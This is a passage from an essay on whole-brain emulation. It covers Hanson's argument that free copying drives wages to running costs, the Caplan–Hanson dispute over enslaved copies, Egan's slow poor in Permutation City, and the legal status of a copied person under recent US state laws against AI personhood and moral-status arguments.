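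There is also some evidence against the conjecture. In *Emerging Media Use and Acceptance of Digital Immortality*, Mou, Lan and Lu (2025) surveyed 462 Chinese adults, with an average age of about 24, on whether they would welcome the transfer of consciousness and memories to a computer. Those who made broad use of chatbots, virtual humans, virtual reality and video games were the most accepting. They may have liked new technology to begin with, and welcoming the procedure is not the same as treating the copies it produces fairly. Even so, if contact with artificial characters made people contemptuous of digital life in general, one would expect these users to be less accepting.

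AI imitations of the dead arrived before emulated people, and that order may matter more than how often people use either technology. The imitations are already called "griefbots" and "deadbots", and journalists will probably use one of these words for the first emulated person because their readers already know them.

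## How free copying sets wages and ranks among emulated people

Robin Hanson thinks that emulated people's pay would fall to little more than the cost of the computers they run on, even if nobody disliked them. He sketched the argument in 1994 and built *The Age of Em* on it. In the book he assumes that emulations are cheap and easy to copy, then applies textbook economics to everything from wages to marriage. Most of the ranks he predicts among emulated people follow from this fall in pay.

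### Why wages fall to the running cost

Let w be the hourly wage for some kind of work, and let c be the running cost, which is the cost of the hardware, energy and upkeep an emulated person needs for an hour of that work. Suppose anyone may start another copy of a trained worker, and making the copy costs almost nothing.

1. While w is higher than c, each new copy brings in w − c for every hour she works, so somebody has a reason to start one.
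2. The new copy is as good at the job as the last one and competes for the same customers.
3. Customers buy more hours only if the price drops, so w falls a little with each copy.
4. When w has fallen to c, nobody gains by starting another.

Among biological workers, a shortage of bookkeepers can last for years because each new one takes two decades to raise and train, but an emulated bookkeeper can be copied without that delay.

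Hanson's 1994 essay describes the same process from the worker's side. An investor offers to lend an emulated contract lawyer the money for a computer and body for a copy of herself. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living on what is left after the loan payments. Most lawyers might refuse, but one who accepts can keep taking such loans until wages fall to the lowest income she would live on. By then her copies hold a large share of the jobs in contract law. The wage therefore depends on the capable lawyer willing to work for the least, and Hanson expects investors to look for her.

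In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson describes the wage as the cost of hardware, plus a share of the cost of training, plus whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive workers to compete for the same type of job. If it costs $500,000 to train a bookkeeper, and 10,000 copies of her each work 50,000 hours, training adds a tenth of a cent to the hourly wage. The extra payoff is harder to estimate. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that once copies of 1,000 different people compete for jobs, and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

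Suppose the firms in a port buy 1,000 hours of bookkeeping a week at $40 an hour, and an emulated bookkeeper costs $2 an hour to run. Assume also a demand elasticity of 2, so that dividing the wage by some factor multiplies the hours bought by the square of that factor. Copying cuts the wage from $40 to $2, a factor of 20, so the firms buy 20² = 400 times as many hours, or 400,000 a week. Total weekly pay rises twentyfold, from $40,000 to $800,000, but hourly pay falls by 95 per cent, and running costs take up all of the new total.

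A 400-fold increase in the bookkeeping a port buys is hard to believe, but the wage doesn't depend on it. With an elasticity of 1, the firms would buy 20,000 hours for the same $40,000 as before, and the wage would still end at $2 an hour. The elasticity determines how many copies there are. On these numbers, the shipping firm that pays its emulated bookkeeper a third of her predecessor's wage would be paying her about $13 an hour. That is more than six times her running cost, so on Hanson's argument the wage would last only until somebody started more copies of her.

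Economists call wages like these Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until most people earn just enough to survive. The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University and a persistent critic of his, wrote on Econlib that this theory has failed for biological people for centuries but holds once someone can copy minds like software.

Hanson stresses that this kind of poverty need not involve hunger, sickness, pain or dirt, because pleasant virtual surroundings cost little compared with running a brain. But a worker earning $2 an hour would have nothing to spare, so she could not pay a lawyer or stop work for a month to look for a better employer.

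### Who gets the money

Each of the following variations changes one assumption in the example.

| Change to the example | Wage | Hours bought each week | Who gets the part above $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: copying is free | $2 | 400,000 | Nobody |
| One person holds the only good scan and charges a $2 licence fee | $4 | 100,000 | The holder of the scan |
| The law caps copies at 16,000 hours of work | $10 | 16,000 | The holders of permits to copy |
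| There is hardware for only 25,000 hours | $8 | 25,000 | The owners of the hardware |

Suppose the law lets the original, or her heirs, charge a fee of r for each hour a copy works. Starting a copy is then profitable only while w is above c + r, so the wage settles at w = c + r. If no other scan can do the job, the rights holder sets the fee that earns her the most. With an elasticity of 2, her income is proportional to r/(c + r)², which is greatest when r equals c. She charges $2 an hour and collects $200,000 a week, five times what the port used to pay all its human bookkeepers. If an equally good bookkeeper then licenses her own scan for less, competition pushes the fee back towards zero. A thief who runs a stolen copy can also undercut the fee, and Hanson warned in 1994 that an upload who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of enslaved copies.

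A copy receives the licence fee only if she owns the rights to her scan. If Tomas's scan earned a fee, his widow Ines might inherit it and live on the labour of a copy she had refused to recognise as her husband.

A cap on copying may or may not help the copies, depending on who holds the permits. Copies who hold their own permits earn $10 an hour and have $8 left after running costs, but if employers hold the permits, a copy may still receive only the $2 it takes to run her. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could limit copying and keep wages up, but thinks it would require intrusive surveillance. He also argues that businesspeople would evade minimum wages by secretly running copies of themselves, and that places that enforced minimum wages would lose out to places that did not.

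When hardware is scarce, employers and copies bid up its rent until the running cost reaches $8. The bookkeeper's pay is then four times higher, but she is no better off because her running cost has risen with it. Hanson expects such shortages to be brief because factories can keep making more hardware. In Angle Journal's *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), he also argues that this would make the economy grow rapidly. Today each additional machine adds less than the last because the supply of workers can't keep up, whereas factories that build hardware for emulated people are also making workers. In *The Age of Em* he estimates that such an economy would double every few weeks.

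The gains go to people who own what copies need but cannot easily multiply, such as well-placed land, computing hardware and sought-after scans. Many of these owners could be biological. Hanson wrote in 1994 that if most people held shares in firms that lend to uploads, they could stop working and still get richer. Caplan makes the same point on Econlib, comparing biological people to shareholders, whom ordinary employees hardly dominate. He also reports on Econlib that he and Hanson agreed almost completely by the end of an earlier conversation that humans would live well above subsistence, while the far more numerous machines would earn only enough to keep running.

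Biological people who own nothing but their ability to work would do worse than the copies, since $2 an hour would not cover their food and shelter. Hanson told io9 that such people might have to rely on charity, and that emulated people's charity might be a chance to become emulated too. This would not happen at once. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which machines at first raise human wages by making people more productive, and later take over so many jobs that wages fall as fast as computer prices.

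*Racing Toward the Spike* quotes Hanson's view that an upload who limited her copying might turn a nest egg into "fabulous wealth". So on his account the economic divide is between those who own assets and those who don't, and both groups include emulated and biological people. Taxing copies to compensate the losers would be awkward because, as Hanson admits in a footnote to the 1994 essay, such a tax would, counted per copy, take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

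### Would employers own their workers?

Hanson told io9 that supply and demand determine the price of labour but not who owns the worker, yet he expects little slavery. A slave owner's profit is the value of the slave's work minus the cost of keeping her. If free bookkeepers work for $2 an hour and cost $2 an hour to run, owning one yields no profit, and guarding her costs extra. A reader commenting on *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson's main post on the subject at Overcoming Bias, added that if free and enslaved labour cost almost the same, even a slight preference among customers for free labour would put slave owners out of business.

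Writing for Econlib in 2016, Bryan Caplan argued that a large majority of emulated people would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He thinks most people would not see them as human, so the law would not protect them. He predicted that people would treat them worse than other mammals and more like characters in a videogame. Biological people would also choose which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in, and without moral or legal barriers they would choose whatever paid best.

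Caplan then finds only one reason a self-interested employer would not use slaves, which is that the employer can't tell how much a worker is capable of. Copying would solve that problem. An employer could start a few dozen copies, give them "life-or-death incentives", see what they achieved and torture any later copy who fell short. He would have little fear of revolt because he would have chosen docile people to copy. Caplan doubts that emulated people would be conscious, so he considers this a great outcome for humanity. Someone who thinks they would be conscious could accept the same forecast and be horrified by it.

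Hanson answered with a review of the economics of slavery. He treats slavery as ownership of control over a person's pain, actions and income. Owners tended to take full control when the work was simple, such as rowing a galley or picking cotton. When it required judgement or a pleasant manner, they more often let slaves organise their own work and keep some of the earnings, or turned ownership into a debt. He expects jobs to become more complex, which would make full control efficient in only a few. He also notes that an emulated person who is short of money can run more slowly and stay free. The first people scanned would be well-paid volunteers in a world that forbids slavery, and would not agree to become slaves.

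Some of this reply is weak. Hanson argues that employers have little reason to want docility because it tends to go with neuroticism and less openness to new ideas. But a correlation across the population hardly matters to an employer who can copy one exceptional person. He needs only one bookkeeper who is both docile and brilliant, just as Hanson's investor needs only one lawyer who will work for very little. Hanson also says slaves were about 10 per cent of the American South's population, but the 1860 census counted roughly a third.

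Supervision is a problem for Caplan's argument. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, pointed out that if an owner checked once a day on workers running 1,000 times faster than him, they would experience years between checks. The owner could appoint emulated overseers who run at the workers' speed, but McCluskey expects them to sympathise with the workers, as human managers do.

The dispute depends partly on the size of the gap between the wage, w, and the running cost, c. Hanson's argument works when the gap has closed. When the first emulated bookkeeper starts work, the market wage is still $40 an hour and she costs $2 an hour to run, so her owner makes $38. Even after competition lowers wages, Hanson's own estimate allows a wage of four times the running cost, which would leave an owner $6 an hour. Slavery would therefore be most profitable at the beginning, while legislatures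 were still deciding the legal status of emulated people.

The other decisive premise is that the law would allow slavery. Hanson concedes that if it did, and somebody enslaved even one productive worker, copies of her could fill a whole slave sector. Caplan assumes the law would allow this because people would feel no sympathy for emulated people. The AIMS survey supports him only in part. Fewer than half of Americans backed a ban on forced labour by sentient AIs, but brain copies ranked first for moral concern, so his claim that people would see them as videogame characters looks too strong.

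If the law did not address emulated people, the most likely outcome might be something close to debt bondage, rather than Caplan's torture chamber or Hanson's free market. This is an inference from both men's arguments. In Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that the harder it is for a worker to change jobs, the more she resembles a slave. A copy made on credit owes money for her computer from the moment she wakes up. If the lender also controls that computer and can pause her, she cannot easily leave, even if nobody owns her.

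### Speed, clans and short lives

Hanson expects emulated people who earn wages to earn about the same, so their rank would depend much more on speed than on pay. Over a wide range, a mind that runs twice as fast needs about twice as much hardware. He told io9 that very cheap emulated people might run at a thousandth of human speed, while others that cost a billion times as much might run a million times faster than humans. A typical emulated office worker would run about 1,000 times faster than a human, so a one-minute wait for a client's answer would feel to her like nearly 17 hours.

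People who work together need to run at similar speeds. Hanson therefore expects them to gather at a few standard speeds, each about eight times the one below it, and to form something like a class at each. Managers would generally run faster than the people they manage. Faster people would have more wealth and other marks of status, and the cultures at different speeds would drift apart. A slower person could not catch up by working harder, because she would experience fewer working hours in the same period.

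Running an emulated person more slowly saves money only up to a point. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that a mind running at half speed needs half the computing power but about the same amount of memory. The hourly cost is therefore roughly hs + m, where s is speed relative to a human's, h is the hourly cost of computing at human speed and m is the hourly cost of memory. If h is $1.99 and m is one cent, an emulated person would cost about 21 cents an hour at a tenth of human speed, about 1.2 cents at a thousandth and still about one cent at a millionth. Below some speed, slowing down further would take away more of the person's life and save almost nothing.

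Hanson calls the set of all copies of one original a clan, and every emulated person belongs to one. He predicts that most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive clans, each known by a single name, such as John. Members of a clan would trust one another more than relatives do today, so they would borrow, invest and negotiate with employers together. The top clans would know one another well and discriminate against less common ones. A copy of an ordinary surveyor such as Tomas might therefore face prejudice from other emulated people as well as from biological ones.

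The most disturbing of Hanson's ranks is the spur, a copy who starts in the morning, works for eight hours and then ends. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work because they need no paid rest. An ordinary worker works for eight hours and rests for sixteen, so each hour of work has to pay for three hours of running. If she costs $2 per hour worked, each hour of running costs about 67 cents, which is all a spur costs per hour worked. On routine tasks that don't require her to remember yesterday, a worker who wants time to rest would be competing with copies of herself who cost a third as much.

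Hanson thinks that emulated people would regard the end of a spur as forgetting. In 1994 he compared it to losing one's memory of a party after drinking too much. People who disagreed would refuse to make spurs and lose work to people who made them, so in time most workers would see it as forgetting. That explains why the practice could spread without force, but it doesn't show that a particular spur will feel calm when it is about to end and the other copy will live on.

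In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, Paul Durham has himself scanned five times for his own research. Each time he is sure that the copy will cooperate, but the first four shut themselves down within 15 minutes of waking. He disables the exit for the fifth. Before the scan, Durham had taken secret comfort in knowing that one version of him would stay outside the simulation, and the copy loses that comfort when he wakes up inside it. The novel isn't evidence of how real copies would feel, but it shows how someone could consent in good faith to a copy's fate and be wrong about how he would feel as the copy.

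Hanson expects emulated minds to become inflexible after a few centuries of experience, as other complex systems do, and those too old to compete would retire. Running at a very slow speed would cost little, so a retiree could live almost indefinitely on modest savings if interest rates were high enough and no war or revolution destroyed the computers. He compares retirees to ghosts. In the virtual spaces he describes, the default view would leave out some retirees and spurs, though other people could ask to see them. This display setting would be a form of what Link and Phelan call separation.

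### The slow poor of *Permutation City*

Egan's emulated people, by contrast, are poor because few employers want their labour. The novel's computers are so slow that even the richest Copies run at no more than a seventeenth of human speed, and Copies with less money run slower still. Farnell highlights the novel's phrase for this dependence on money, the "economics of ontology". Even at the top speed, an eight-hour working day takes more than five and a half days in the outside world. Few relatives visit, because an afternoon at a Copy's speed takes half a week of their own time, and most prefer to exchange video recordings.

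The richest Copies run on private computers that a trust fund owns and manages. The others buy computing power on a world market with constantly changing prices, and their programs move to wherever it is cheapest. Durham's copy doesn't know which city he is running in. The blog Strata of the World (2018) describes the result as virtual slums, whose inhabitants run tens or hundreds of times slower than real time. They are too slow for most jobs, so they can't earn new income. When prices rise too far, a poor Copy may stop running and wait as a stored file.

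A Copy who lives on interest can run only as fast as her income allows. Suppose she has $100,000 invested at 3 per cent, which gives her $3,000 a year. If running at the top speed, one seventeenth that of a biological person, costs $60,000 a year, she can afford a twentieth of it. She then runs 340 times slower than a biological person and experiences little more than one day a year. If the price of computing doubles, she experiences about half a day. She can't work to earn more, because she would hear of any job long after somebody else had taken it.

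Some of the poor respond by giving up on the outside world. They call themselves the Solipsist Nation, after a philosophical book, and redesign their surroundings and their own minds without caring how slowly they run. One of them, Peer, reasons that running at even one instruction per millennium would make no difference to him. He may be right about his experience, but he still depends on a computer that someone outside controls.

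Both kinds of poverty depend on how the wage, w, compares with the cost of running a copy, c. In Hanson's world c is far below the human wage, so employers start copies until w falls to c. In Egan's world c is more than a slow worker can earn, so nobody starts copies for their labour and existing ones live on savings. If an emulated bookkeeper cost $400 an hour to run, no firm would hire her to do $40-an-hour work, but a dying shipowner might pay $400 an hour to go on living as an emulation. Hardware tends to get cheaper, so a society might go through Egan's stage first and Hanson's later. The public would then meet rich survivors first, followed by poorer ones, and later the cheap workers.

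A minimum wage or a cap on copies might help some of Hanson's workers, but it would not help Egan's slow poor, who need computing time or an income that doesn't depend on work.

### Growth, resources and machines that were never human

Caplan rejects the extraordinary growth Hanson predicts. He writes on Econlib that the world economy will never double in a year, let alone a month, because there are too many political, technological and social bottlenecks. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked in reply which bottleneck no amount of technology could remove. The wage result can still hold if growth is slower. If hardware takes decades to become plentiful, the port stays in the scarce-hardware case for longer, and computer owners collect the difference in the meantime.

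*Cosmic expansion vs uploads economics?* raises the opposite objection. If uploads could surround the sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), they would have so many resources that ordinary economic assumptions might no longer hold. Abundant energy would lower the cost of running a copy, but people could still make more copies until wages fell to that lower cost. Wages would stay high only if resources grew faster than the number of copies, or if too few people wanted to make copies. Eli Dourado, in *The behavioral economics of strong AI*, accepts the basic economics, including the conclusion that people without capital would live at subsistence, but suspects that human behaviour might change the scenario.

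Competition from AI not copied from a human is a much more serious problem for Hanson. *The Age of Em* assumes that such AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulated people arrive. He based this partly on conversations with experienced AI researchers, who typically told him that their subfield had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance in twenty years. He told io9 that, at that rate, AI would need another two to four centuries. Progress since then has been far faster. Language models now write software and draft contracts, but nobody has emulated a mouse brain.

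Hanson wrote in 1994 that human-level AI at a competitive price would end the upload era, so the dispute is about timing. Judging by the present pace of AI and brain emulation research, it now looks more likely than not that AI will reach that point before uploads exist, at least for office work. This inference would fail if AI stalled well short of what a good bookkeeper can do.

Readers of the Econlib posts made the same objection in practical terms. One commenter on Econlib (2016) asked whether anybody would emulate the world's best taxi driver to run a self-driving car. Mark Bahner, commenting on Caplan's post, added that people would demand rights for an emulated human, such as a minimum wage, so employers would prefer machines without emotions. If he is right, laws that protect emulated people could also make employers less willing to hire them.

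Suppose an AI system does an hour of bookkeeping for 50 cents. No firm will pay an emulated bookkeeper more than that, but she costs $2 an hour to run, so she loses at least $1.50 for every hour she works. She can slow down to make her savings last, but that makes her even less useful to an employer. Cheap AI would leave Hanson's badly paid workers unemployed, like Egan's.

Some work might remain for people whose customers want a human mind or one particular person. Hanson expects the rich to keep biological servants as status symbols, and they might want emulated companions too. If Ines accepted the copy of Tomas, she would not want a cheaper surveyor in his place. If nobody else would pay for his work, how fast he ran would depend on her income.

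## The legal position of a software copy

An emulated person can keep her wages only if the law allows her to own property. Under the law of Idaho or England in late 2026, she almost certainly couldn't own any. No court has had to decide the legal status of a copy of a dead person, so any answer is an inference from rules written for bodies, companies and computer files.

### What a legal person is

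A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and duties, own property and sue in its own name. Companies are legal persons because the arrangement is useful, whether or not a company can feel anything. If forty people pool their money to buy a ship, a company can own the ship, borrow against it and be sued if the ship hits a pier. The company survives when one of the forty dies, and its owners normally risk only the money they put in.

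*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes two theories of what makes something a legal person. The orthodox theory defines a person as anything with legal rights or duties. This fits companies well but animals badly, because cruelty laws arguably give animals rights, yet American courts still refuse to call them persons. The legal theorist Visa Kurki therefore treats personhood as a bundle of separate "incidents". Active incidents include making contracts and standing trial, while passive ones include owning property, not being property, and counting as the victim of a crime. A baby has only the passive incidents, whereas enslaved Americans could stand trial but had almost none of the passive protections. Kurki's theory is more useful for emulated people because it lets a legislature decide on each incident separately. For example, it could protect an emulated person from deletion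 but not allow her to run a company.

### A death in Idaho

Suppose the bookkeeper is called Ruth and lives in Boise, Idaho. When she dies, she leaves a husband, a daughter, a house, some savings and a car loan. A company then scans her brain and starts a copy two months later.

Who owns the copy depends mostly on the contract Ruth signed. If she kept the rights to her scan, they probably pass to her heirs, so her daughter could inherit the copy. If she signed them away, the company keeps them. In England, the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirms that a digital thing can be personal property even if it fits neither of the traditional categories. But judges must still decide which digital things qualify, and they have usually refused to treat mere information as property. Either way, whoever controls the computer has the practical advantages of ownership.

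**Does the copy keep Ruth's property?** Under Idaho's probate code, Ruth's property passed to her heirs when she died, subject to her debts and the costs of the estate. The code lets a person whom a court wrongly declared dead recover what the executor still holds and, as far as is fair, what the heirs received. To use this rule, the copy would have to show that Ruth never died. But Idaho, like most American states, counts people as dead when their breathing and circulation, or all functions of their brain, have irreversibly stopped. Ruth meets this bodily test because her brain has been cut into slices, and a judge would have to apply it even if they believed that a person continues where her memories do.

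Ruth's death ended her marriage, so her copy is not married and her husband can marry somebody else. The lender on her car loan can claim against her estate, but if the estate runs out of money, the lender can't pursue the copy, who has no legal capacity to owe anything. This protection does little for the copy, because her pay goes to her owner.

**Is stopping her homicide?** Idaho law defines murder as the unlawful killing of a human being. English judges still use Edward Coke's seventeenth-century phrase, a "reasonable creature" under the king's peace, and take it to mean a human being born alive. An owner who deleted the copy would therefore probably commit no crime. A stranger who deleted her without permission could go to prison for destroying data, with the owner as the victim. Pausing her is reversible, so it would not be killing even if she counted as human, though doing the same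 to a biological person would be a serious crime. Idaho's cruelty law, which protects a dog even from its owner, would not cover her.

Idaho's legislature put its ban on AI personhood in the part of the code that covers who may be a party to a lawsuit. If a company there erased ten years of memories from its copy of a dead woman, Ruth, the copy could not sue. Ruth's executor might sue if the company had promised Ruth to leave the memories alone, but any damages would go to her estate, not to the copy. Her heirs might also prefer a settlement to a trial.

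### Putting money aside for a copy

Ruth could have arranged some protection before she died. In a trust, a trustee holds property for someone else's benefit. An ordinary private trust needs a beneficiary who can enforce it, which rules out the copy, but American states make exceptions for pets. Idaho also allows trusts for other private purposes if somebody has the power to enforce them. Under that rule, Ruth could have left her savings to a trustee with instructions to buy the file, rent computers and keep the copy running, and named her sister as the enforcer. English judges accept private purpose trusts only in a few old categories, such as the care of a grave or a particular animal, and limit how long they last.

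In England, a company would be the more natural device. It could own the file, sign contracts for the copy's work and save her wages. British law requires at least one human director, who would have great power over her. American law on limited liability companies is looser. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a founder could set up such a company, commit it to following a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving the program in control. If courts accepted this, a copy might run the company that owned her. Liebman cites a related argument by Linda Halsey that Idaho should repeal its ban because the ban conflicts with the legal personhood of companies operated by AI.

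These arrangements are expensive. In the earlier wage example, running an emulated bookkeeper costs about 67 cents an hour, or roughly $5,800 a year without a break. At a return of 3 per cent, a trust would need about $195,000 to pay for that, before the trustee's fees. The median American household had a net worth of about $193,000 in 2022, according to the Federal Reserve, much of it in the family home. If running costs were two hundred times higher, as they might be at first, the trust would need $39 million.

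A copy who wakes up with nothing can't save for a trust, because she can't legally own money. A generous employer could set one up for her, but then her security would depend on the person who profits from her work. So trusts and companies would mostly protect copies whose originals were rich, and would give rich families less reason to campaign for a law that protected all the others.

### Laws against AI personhood

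Since 2022, several American states have passed laws to stop courts from treating AI as a person, or to exclude it from the legal meaning of "person". Their sponsors had concerns other than emulated people. Liebman recounts that Tammy Nichols, who sponsored the Idaho law, warned her colleagues about an orangutan with legal rights and a planned robot brothel in Texas. Her first draft denied personhood to "animals", which would have included human beings, so she revised it to say "nonhuman animals" and to protect existing companies. In Tennessee, the sponsors pointed to robot chief executives and chatbots on election ballots, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

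| State | Status in late 2026 | Relevant wording | Would it cover an emulated person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | In force since 2022 | No personhood for "artificial intelligence" or "inanimate objects" | Probably |
| North Dakota | In force since 2023 | "Person" excludes artificial intelligence and inanimate objects | Probably |
| Utah | In force since 2024 | No personhood for AI, inanimate objects and nine other categories | Probably, though there is a gap |
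| Tennessee | Enacted in April 2026 | "Person" excludes AI, "a software program" and any machine | Yes |
| Ohio | Bill in committee | AI includes software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" | Yes |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House, stopped in the Senate | AI systems are not persons | Depends on the meaning of "AI" |

The Idaho text reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Personhood Status* (2022) does not define artificial intelligence. An emulated person could argue that nobody designed her intelligence and that it is as natural as it was in her biological brain. She could add that the legislature only forbade officials to *grant* personhood, and that she is keeping the personhood she already had. A judge could answer that a program on a server is artificial by any ordinary meaning of the word, even if it has an I.D. card and a birthday. The definition in the North Dakota Legislative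 Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* raises the same question, although Liebman points out that it governs how to read the state's statutes and does not directly forbid anyone to grant personhood.

Utah's list is incomplete. AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024) gives the full text, which again leaves AI undefined. The last category is any other member of a "taxonomic domain" that is not a human being, defined as a member of *Homo sapiens*. Taxonomic domains are biologists' broadest groups of living things, such as bacteria, so software does not belong to one. If a court decided that an emulated person was neither AI nor an inanimate object, this category would not cover her. But she would still have to persuade the court to recognise her as a person, and the sponsor told senators that the bill identified personhood with being human, "and that's it".

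Tennessee's law leaves much less room for argument. The bill tracker FastDemocracy summarises the enacted law as excluding AI, algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and machines from the meaning of "person". An emulated person is a program on a computer, so the exclusion applies whether or not her intelligence counts as artificial. The original bill, available on LegiPlex, went further and defined a natural person as a living member of *Homo sapiens*.

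Ohio's bill is the most thorough. Under Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, no AI system could marry, own property or serve as a company director, and whoever was responsible for the system would own whatever it earned. The bill would also declare AI "nonsentient" for all purposes of state law. Ruth's copy might object that she *has* human cognitive functions and doesn't simulate them, but the legislature would already have settled that point against her. WVXU's *AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, told reporters he mainly wanted to keep AI out of financial and legal decisions. Claggett also chairs the committee considering the bill. News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* reports that after the November 2026 election he said none of the committee's eight AI bills, including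 a ban on AI marriage, was ready for a vote. The deadline is mid-December.

Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2, but the Senate did not take it further. The sponsor told HPPR that he might bring back some of his ideas (*Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) listed further bills with Utah's eleven categories as pending in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri in June. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, challenged the Utah law in January 2025, arguing that legislators were dictating legal conclusions to judges. A trial court dismissed the case that May without deciding whether the law was constitutional.

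The people who wrote these laws may therefore have excluded emulated people without meaning to. That might make the laws easier to change, since a later legislature can repeal any of them and few voters have strong feelings about emulation yet. But the first emulated people would need the change immediately, and their owners would have a reason to oppose it and the money to do so.

### Civil death

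Courts have treated living people as dead before. Under the old English rule of civil death, a man who took monastic vows was dead in law. He could make a will beforehand, and his heirs took his property while he was still alive. Certain criminals suffered civil death as well. Under the French civil code of 1804, a convict sentenced to it lost his property to his heirs, his marriage legally ended, and he could go to court only through a special representative. France abolished the punishment in 1854.

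Until 2022, a Rhode Island "civil death" law treated prisoners serving life sentences as dead with respect to property, marriage and civil rights. Two of these prisoners tried to sue the state over injuries in prison, including a man who said an exposed hot pipe had burned him. A lower court dismissed their claims because they were legally dead and so could not sue. The Rhode Island Supreme Court then struck the law down because it denied prisoners access to the courts.

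Ruth's copy would lose the same things as the French convict, and the heirs would again benefit. But the convict had committed a crime and the monk had taken a vow, while the copy would have done nothing to cause her loss. She would also lack a protection that both men kept. Civil death took away their rights over property and family, but the law still recognised that they were alive, and killing them was murder.

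A person can also become legally dead by mistake. Donald Miller disappeared from his home in Ohio in 1986, and a court declared him dead in 1994. In 2013 he asked a judge to reverse the ruling. The judge could see that Miller was alive but refused, because Ohio allowed only three years for such a change. Miller's former wife had opposed the request, since she might have had to repay benefits she had received after his supposed death. A software copy, which has no body, should expect at least as much difficulty in being recognized as alive, especially once the heirs have spent the inheritance.

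### The argument from no relevant difference

None of this shows that the law would be unjust. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that some possible artificial beings deserve the same moral consideration as humans.

1. If one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why.
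2. There could be artificial beings that do not differ from humans in any relevant way.

It follows that some possible artificial beings deserve consideration similar to that of humans. Denying the first premise would make ethics arbitrary, so most of the dispute is about the second. Schwitzgebel and Garza think only psychological and social properties matter directly, so what someone is made of matters only if it affects how she thinks, feels or is related to others.

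Ruth's copy is about as strong a candidate for legal protection as one could design. It has Ruth's fears and habits, and knows which stair creaks in the house where her husband still lives. If the copy has the same mental life as Ruth, a defender of the law has to explain why losing her body should also mean losing the right not to be killed.

One possible difference is that she can be copied, and Schwitzgebel and Garza accept that this could matter. If someone splits into five nearly identical people and one dies ten minutes later, that seems less tragic than the death of a person who never split. But they see no general reason to value artificial lives less, and an artificial person with a thousand years ahead of her might lose more by dying than a woman of eighty. On this view, a judge might treat the deletion of Ruth's copy more leniently if a backup from the same morning survived, but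 would have no such reason for leniency if the latest backup was five years old.

Supporters of rights for software copies also argue from gradual replacement, the kind of procedure Moravec imagined. If replacing one small part of a brain with an artificial equivalent leaves a person's rights unchanged, repeating the step until nothing biological remains should also leave them unchanged. The argument is weakest in assuming that each artificial part preserves everything relevant, including conscious experience, which opponents deny.

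### If nobody is there

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument that running a program is not enough for a mind. He imagined a man in a room who answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. People outside think the man speaks Chinese, but he understands none of it. Searle also considered a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, which is close to an emulation. In this version, water pipes replace the neurons and the man opens and closes the valves. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the system reproduces the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to cause understanding, just as a computer model of a storm doesn't make anything wet.

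The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that no single neuron understands Chinese either. Some opponents of machine consciousness don't rely on the room. According to neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another. An ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness, whatever program it ran. Ruth's copy could then beg for her life in Ruth's exact words and feel nothing, because the copied pattern would produce those words whether or not the copy felt anything.

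If that is right, excluding the copy does not wrong her, because there is nobody to wrong. Deleting her might still be cruel to Ruth's husband. Giving her rights could harm real people, because money that might have gone to Ruth's daughter would pay for the copy's electricity. A state could still make the copy a legal person for convenience, as it does with companies, but it would owe her nothing.

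Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that Searle did not rule out conscious machines in general, and that their argument requires only that one kind be possible. This defends their conclusion, but it gives less support to rights for Ruth's copy, who runs on the particular computers her owner rents. If Tononi is right, she might not deserve rights on those computers but deserve them on chips wired more like a brain. Whether the argument from no relevant difference is stronger than the denial depends on whether she is conscious, and nobody has a test that a court could use to find out.

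### What to do without an answer

Schwitzgebel and Garza propose two rules for designers. An artificial being should provoke reactions that match its moral status, and designers should avoid making beings whose status is unclear. The second rule would stop anyone from starting Ruth's copy until science had made more progress. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whom Liebman cites, wants a moratorium on all research that could produce artificial suffering. Either policy would also disappoint people who had paid for a scan hoping to wake up.

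Tony Rost, writing in The Regulatory Review, proposes changing the laws against AI personhood instead of repealing them. They could expire after ten years unless legislators renewed them, or a report from a body such as the National Academies could force a review. Rost cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI would have some kind of inner experience within a decade. He doesn't think these odds call for precautions now, but he thinks they are reason enough to make sure the laws are reviewed later. The researchers were asked about AI systems, and they might well give a higher estimate for an emulated human.

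A review in ten years would not help a copy whose owner deletes her before then. Kurki's separate incidents suggest a more limited protection, which none of these writers proposes for emulated people. A legislature could require a court order before anyone deleted or altered a copy, and appoint a guardian to speak for her, while leaving marriage and inheritance for later. An owner who couldn't afford to run her could store her. If she turned out to feel nothing, the protection would have wasted some disk space and a guardian's fees. If she turned out to be conscious, she would still exist, though she might have spent decades in storage while her legal status was undecided.

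## What earlier disputes over unfree and cheap labour suggest

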